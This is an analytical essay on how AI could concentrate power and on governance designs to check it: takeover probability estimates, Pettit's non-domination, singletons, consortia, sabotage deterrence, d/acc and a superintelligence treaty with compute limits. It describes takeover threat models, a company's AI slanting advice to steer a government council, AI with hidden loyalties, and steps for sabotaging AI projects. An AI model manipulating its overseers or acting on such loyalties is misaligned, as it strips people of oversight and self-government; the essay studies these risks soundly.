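Some of what Forethought described in its April 2025 analysis is now closer to happening. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a well-secured simulated network on every attempt. But no army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots, and there will be pressure to make military AI obey the law. A robot that would refuse an illegal order might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Whether it would refuse depends on who writes its instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

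### Taking over quietly

A small group could also gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, where the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters are getting rich and don't mind.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives another invented example, closer to what supporters of a single controller have in mind. The American government merges all its AI projects under one council to stay ahead of China. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, the company's AI systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The company's executives could seize the council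 by force, but they don't need to, because every briefing is already slanted in their favor.

The company had a minority of the votes, so rules about seats and majorities would not have caught the problem. The other members needed advice from a system the company hadn't built, but merging the projects had left them without one.

80,000 Hours also describes forces that make a takeover less likely. People who are powerful now will fight hard to stay powerful. Competition could give the public good AI models, and AI could make governments more transparent. Taking over one institution also wouldn't amount to ruling the world, because no single institution now makes all the important decisions. A coup in Washington would leave Beijing, Delhi and Brussels with their own governments. This last protection would disappear if the world had already given one body the power to overrule everyone else.

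### A 23 per cent chance

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by an author known on the forum LessWrong as nonplus (2026), is one of the few attempts to estimate this risk. It was published in Forethought's newsletter on November 26th 2026 and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

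More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders have a combined probability of about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total risk. They are less likely mainly because the company's government would probably notice and could intervene.

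The author is open about how much of this is guesswork. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model adds no evidence, but it is useful because it stops someone from believing both that every step is unlikely and that the whole is likely. Small changes in the guesses can also change the result a lot. If a takeover requires four steps, each with a 40 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is under 3 per cent. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 13 per cent, about five times as high.

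The 23 per cent estimate also depends on both assumptions holding. If there is only an even chance that they do, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent, plus any chance of such a takeover if they don't. It also doesn't cover whether the 25 people would be bad. Combining the 23 per cent with Seth Herd's guess that 1 to 10 per cent of likely rulers would be truly horrible gives about a 0.2 to 2 per cent chance of a takeover by horrible people. But people who would seize the world are not a random sample. If half of them were horrible, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The disagreement about character therefore affects the result more than the one about how likely a takeover is.

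The estimates give little support for taking AI away from companies and giving it to a single state. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei told CBS in September he feared one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company. The November figures support his worry, though the view also suits his interests, since he heads a company that a government might want to take over.

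### The prize

Concentrating control in one place also makes it more valuable to seize. Someone who seized one of six AI powers would get only a share of the world's strongest systems and face five alarmed rivals, while someone who seized the only one might control everything permanently. That possibility would attract more attempts, especially from people who care about power above all. Forethought suggests that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. A project that has already collected the best chips, models and weapons in one place may give them that chance.

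Supporters of a single controller can reply that one holder of the technology is easier to guard than six. That is true of threats from outside, but most of the dictators in Milan Svolik's study who lost power lost it to insiders, who already have access. The danger is probably greatest while the controller is still being built, when many people have access and nobody's hold on power is secure. Once the machine army is finished, a coup may be almost impossible, which would leave whoever is in charge at that point in control.

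Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of the technology has a 1 per cent chance a year of coming under the control of the wrong people. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening to a single controller is about 39 per cent. With six independent holders, there is a 95 per cent chance that it happens to at least one, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance that it happens to all six. If the other holders can contain a bad one, six are much safer than one. But if one bad holder can kill everybody with a plague, a single controller is safer, because the 95 per cent chance matters most. The six might also fail together if they all bought their AI from the same company and the AI had a hidden loyalty.

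A contest that favours bad people also changes the earlier comparison between one holder and many. The hypothetical single controller had a 5 per cent chance of being bad from the start and a 26 per cent chance of being bad at some point within 50 years. If the contest raises the starting chance to 20 per cent, the 50-year chance rises to 38 per cent. That is about the same as the chance of catastrophe from a hundred holders who each carry a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. If each of the hundred carries ten times that risk, catastrophe is almost certain, and the single controller looks better even with a 50 per cent chance of being bad from the start.

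Forethought advises governments not to put AI development into a single project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. People who want a single controller will answer that it is needed, because they expect a catastrophe if many actors hold the technology. They should then have to show that this danger is large enough to justify creating a position that the wrong person could take. They can't show this by citing the good character of their preferred candidate, because someone else may get the job.

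## Can the power be made answerable without losing control of the danger?

Suppose the controller is kind and wise, approves every harmless design, and has never punished a critic. Some philosophers would still object, because everyone else's life depends on one person staying that way.

### The kind master

Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He calls this "freedom as non-domination" and traces it to the Roman republic, whose thinkers held that a slave with a kind master was still unfree.

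Pettit contrasts this view with two others. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin compared a person's options to doors and wanted all of them open, including those the person would never use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. If there is one, people walk through only because he lets them, even if he has never shut a door. Pettit calls this standby control.

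Even if the controller had approved a hundred of an inventor's designs, the inventor might still hesitate to publish a cartoon mocking him. American colonists in the eighteenth century objected to a similar dependence on the goodwill of those in power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) explains that they might have owed London only a penny in tax, but a parliament that could take a penny without their consent could also take all the money they had.

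Pettit thinks a restriction, such as a law against making nerve agents, need not dominate anyone if the people living under it share control of it equally. He suggests two tests. The first is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The second is that people who lose out from a government decision should be able to put it down to tough luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent power. To pass the second test, a government needs voters who can remove it, courts and newspapers that can challenge it, and power divided among its offices so that it can't ignore them.

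If a benevolent controller set up elections and courts but had a loyal machine army and could cancel the elections whenever it liked, people would be voting only with its permission. This problem arises because Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton therefore passes Pettit's test only if the voters themselves hold the supreme power.

The same principle counts against giving the technology to everybody. If every household had an unrestricted machine, any neighbour could kill you at will, and you could not look them in the eye without reason to be afraid. Non-domination therefore supports restricting the technology as well as controlling whoever restricts it. Pettit also accepts that there are other values. Somebody facing a plague might reasonably accept a kind master to stay alive, though that choice would also subject their grandchildren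 to a master.

### No neighbours

Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states, even at the risk of war, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the others. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, so that the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Technology would make that collapse less likely now. In Kant's day an order from London took months to reach India, but a controller with cameras and AI could enforce a rule everywhere at once, which would also make the despotism harder to escape.

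In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that reason requires states to form a world republic, but that a voluntary league will have to do because they don't want one. Kleingeld explains in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* why Kant denied that anyone had the right to force them to join. People who have no state have no legal rights to lose, so on Kant's view even a despotic state is an improvement. But people who already have a state may have courts and a parliament, which a stronger power could abolish.

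But Kleingeld doesn't think this risk was Kant's main reason, because that reason alone would still allow a group of good republics to conquer a tyranny. Kant's deeper objection was that a people should decide for itself which larger state to join, if any. People who hate their dictator may still not want a conqueror's constitution, as revolutionary France discovered. On this view, a controller that took charge of unwilling countries would wrong them even if it governed them better than they had governed themselves.

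Bostrom's more practical worry is that all of civilization would depend on a singleton, with no rivals, emigration or better-run neighbours to limit the damage if it went bad. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Many of those who stayed watched West German television and could see what they were missing. In 1989 thousands escaped through Hungary, and the regime fell within months. People living under a bad singleton would have no other country to compare it with or flee to.

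Bostrom also notes that some singletons would add expensive layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could start a war while other countries were still strong enough to fight. He adds that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

### Handing decisions to machines

The controller might also be a machine. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much power people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. The argument for doing so compares AI to self-driving cars. If the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases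 better than anyone, refusing to let it take charge begins to look irrational, or even unethical.

Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which competes with both their companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocrats' supporters have claimed for thousands of years that autocracy makes better or faster decisions. Even if this were true, he argued, it would not justify giving up self-determination. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his conclusion that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is close to Pettit's view,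 since the objection would hold even if the machine governed perfectly.

Amodei distinguishes AI that runs the world from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry is finding it harder to keep the two apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, including one in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

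The remarks are consistent if what matters is whether people can take the decision back. A passenger who can switch off the self-driving system has standby control over the car, as Pettit's doorkeeper has over the door. A town that lets AI run its water supply keeps that control only while someone there still knows how to run it. People could therefore lose control through many sensible decisions without ever voting to give it up.

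Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made a similar point in a September 2026 essay written in a personal capacity. He argued that people could keep voting and still lose their power once governments no longer needed their taxes or labour. He borrowed James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for constitutional rules that nothing enforces. His remedy, like that of America's founders, was to set one power against another.

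Ball doesn't want to decentralise everything, because the balance would also be wrong in a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions. Ball thinks a small class of serious risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow as possible. AI actions that could harm bystanders should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but people should remain free to use AI anonymously in many other settings. These aims are sensible, but Ball admits to having many more questions than answers about how to achieve them.

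### A short list of prohibitions

Bostrom responds to people who fear a singleton by arguing that it need not resemble the governments they dislike. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, and he sees no reason to assume that it would be rigid or always trying to expand its powers, as large bureaucracies often are.

A controller might enforce only three background rules, banning engineered plagues, unlicensed nuclear weapons, and machines that can make either. It would have no say over taxes, religion or marriage. Most people would be much better off under this controller than under a ruler who decided everything.

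Enforcing even a short list of prohibitions can require a great deal of power. To stop every secret plague laboratory, the controller must be able to look inside every building that might contain one. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would enforce such a list by having everyone wear a camera around their neck. The controller could also use those cameras to find out who planned to vote against it.

Officials often find new uses for such powers. In 2000 the British Parliament passed a law regulating covert surveillance, which ministers defended largely as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 a council in Poole used it to follow a family for nearly three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular primary school. The family complained to a tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully. They could win because the tribunal had authority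 over the council, but no tribunal would have authority over a world controller.

Someone also has to update the list when a new danger appears. If the controller can add to it, the list may grow. A machine that enforced the original three rules and took no further orders would prevent this, but then no one could change a rule if it turned out to ban a cure for cancer.

### Sharing the controls

An international consortium would keep the restriction but divide control among several governments. Forethought's model is the satellite body Intelsat. Eleven countries signed its interim agreement in 1964. The United States had most of the technology and began with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40 per cent, so the United States gave up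 its majority in a technology it dominated, which it had never managed to do with the atomic bomb.

The United States had a practical reason to be generous, because a satellite telephone service is of little use unless other countries build ground stations and join the network. A country whose AI could do nearly all its work would need partners much less by the time it had to negotiate the permanent agreement.

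Countries outside a consortium may also build a rival system. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat at the time, and in 1971 it set up its own network with its allies. Unlike that second satellite network, a second superintelligence might do harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a consortium, reminiscent of the Baruch Plan, as a version of the monopoly strategy that has interested policymakers less than an American project has.

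A consortium also gives more people access to the secret. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor working for Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. For AI, members could encrypt the model's weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them, so no member could run the model without two others. But the model has to run on somebody's computers, and once the members have unlocked it, whoever guards those computers may be able to copy it.

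The main attraction of shared control is that one bad member can't do much alone. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates are malevolent. A single ruler chosen at random will be malevolent 5 per cent of the time. If three people chosen independently rule by majority, at least two of them have to be malevolent to control the decisions, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 per cent. With five members it falls to about 0.1 per cent. The voting rule matters, however. If any one of the three could use the technology alone, the relevant figure would be the chance that at least one is malevolent. That is 14 per cent, nearly three times the risk with a single ruler.

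Real committees rarely draw their members at random. Suppose one founder is chosen by lot and picks the other two, and that a malevolent founder always picks malevolent colleagues while a decent one picks at random. The chance of a malevolent majority is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.052,

which is slightly worse than having the founder rule alone. The committee would mainly make the founder look more accountable.

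Competition for seats makes a committee less safe if malevolent candidates are more likely to win. If a malevolent candidate is ten times as likely as anyone else to win a given seat, each seat has about a 34 per cent chance of going to one, and the chance of a malevolent majority rises to about 27 per cent. If a malevolent candidate is nineteen times as likely to win, each seat has an even chance of going to one, and a committee of three is no safer than a single ruler chosen in the same way. Beyond that, the committee is more dangerous than the single ruler.

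Members may also lose their independence after taking office. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided the Roman world between them. Octavian pushed Lepidus out after seven years and defeated Antony five years later. A lottery would keep the selection fair, but it would put three people who knew nothing about the technology in charge of it, and they could still bribe or threaten one another.

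### Deterrence by sabotage

The great powers could each keep their own AI instead of sharing one project, and threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A rival would escalate its sabotage in steps, starting by spying on the project, perhaps by breaking into its staff's phones. It could then quietly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Building the data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several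 hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already roughly the situation, but that governments would have to maintain it. They recommend that governments tell one another what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakenly attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The result might be a stalemate that delayed superintelligence and left no state in charge of the others.

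Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that such deterrence already exists. It works only if each government believes that superintelligence is close, that a rival believes this too, and that the rival would attack. Governments have often failed to carry out such threats. North Korea gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb, and it was right. It is also much harder to tell when somebody is about to build a superintelligence than a bomb.

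To stop a project, rivals must spot it in time, dare to attack it, and succeed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, they will stop the project only about half the time, because the chances multiply. Even a successful attack may only delay the project. Mowshowitz isn't sure that sabotage would set a well-run project back even a few months, and expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. He also doubts that countries could bomb each other's data centres without starting a full-scale war. He still thinks governments should have the plan ready in case they need it.

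Deterrence would stop any one power from dominating all the others, but most countries are not great powers. Two or three powers, instead of one, would decide which projects to allow, and countries like Brazil or Kenya would have no vote. That is some improvement, since a weaker country can sometimes play one great power off against another.

### Better locks for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make a controller unnecessary. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anybody in charge of them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. Buterin points to Switzerland, which is hard to invade because of its mountains and has long combined local self-government with a good deal of freedom.

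He also reported informal Twitter polls in which most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let one group monopolise it, whichever group he named. His followers aren't representative of the general public, but the results suggest that philosophers aren't the only people who fear a single controller.

Some defences work without anyone knowing what the attack will be. If each person infected with a new disease would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once filters, masks and ultraviolet lamps prevent more than

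1 − 1/R

of those infections. For a disease with an R of 3, they have to prevent two thirds. For one as contagious as measles, with an R of about 15, they have to prevent 93 per cent. The first is plausible in a well-equipped country, and nobody would have to monitor a single laboratory to achieve it. The second would be extremely difficult, and an attacker who could choose the pathogen would choose something like measles.

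Other dangers have no such defence. No filter stops a nuclear bomb that is easy to make, and a city can't move its people underground every time somebody buys a possible part for one, such as a battery. Buterin's approach would therefore make the list of things a controller must prohibit shorter and easier to enforce, but it wouldn't remove the list. The poor might also have to wait for protection. A rich school can install air filters this year, while a village clinic may never get them unless somebody else pays.

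### A treaty not to build it

If nobody can be trusted with a technology, governments could agree that nobody should have it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an agreement in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped developing superintelligence, and stopped others from developing it, until it was safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

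Scher and colleagues would limit the total number of calculations used to train a new model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about four times the limit. Because better methods can train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, the coalition would also ban research that moved towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect.

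To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would find the world's AI chips and put them under inspection. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned level. That is a reasonable margin of safety. But somebody with $50 million could hide 16 chips in each of a hundred garages, and if they could link them efficiently, they would get there in two weeks. Linking them over ordinary internet connections would be much slower, so inspectors would have some time to notice.

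The research ban would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblowers, but ideas are easy to hide, and many governments would welcome the power to question scientists about what they are thinking. They admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present race creates more. They also admit that the agreement would delay useful inventions and require the US to give up its lead, and that there isn't yet the political will for it.

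Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a reason to doubt that the will would last. Armies want abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking, so each side would expect the other to cheat unless there were inspections and a threat of force. The draft includes both. It lets the coalition impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project, which makes the draft closer to deterrence by sabotage than its peaceful purpose suggests. The difference is that the powers would act together under agreed rules rather than against one another.

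They would need to act almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, somebody would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would also have to end well. The council that enforced the ban could also decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build, and its members would be best placed to build it first.

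### Who checks the enforcer?

In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers at AI companies did not think they could safely slow down on their own, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

Every design needs someone to impose restraint. A minimal controller has to raid secret laboratories. A consortium has to stop outsiders from building a rival, and its own members from seizing the shared machine. Deterrence relies on states willing to attack. Even Buterin's defenders would need someone to stop the attacks that no filter or vaccine can block. The treaty's inspectors would need someone to force their way in when a government refused them entry.

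The enforcer then needs a check of its own. Adding another guardian above it doesn't solve the problem, because that guardian would need a check too. Pettit's alternative is to have several bodies check one another, so that courts can overrule ministers, voters can dismiss ministers, and no body has the last word on everything. This works fairly well inside some countries, but it depends on each body being able to stop the others. A court can't stop a controller that has the only machine army, and giving the court its own army would create a second holder of the dangerous technology.

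One partial solution is to let the enforcers stop the technology but not use it. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested building a lock into large AI computers that would let them keep running only if three international bodies all signed a permission each week. Each permission would cover every machine, so the three bodies couldn't switch off an enemy's computers and leave a friend's running. He would use the lock only if milder measures, such as making companies liable for harm, were not enough. Using it would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

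This changes what a malevolent member can do. If 5 per cent of candidates are malevolent, a group of three still has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one. That member could halt the world's large AI computers or demand a ransom not to. A halt could be very damaging if hospitals and power stations depended on those computers. But this power would not give the member a weapon, and people could eventually build new computers without the lock.

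That last safeguard is also the scheme's main weakness, because a government that wanted a secret superintelligence could build computers without the lock too. Somebody would have to find its factory and close it, by force if necessary. Under the draft treaty, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide whether to do so. Each could check the other when they disagreed, but if they agreed to close a factory in India that had broken no rule, no one would have the power to stop them, though India could complain.
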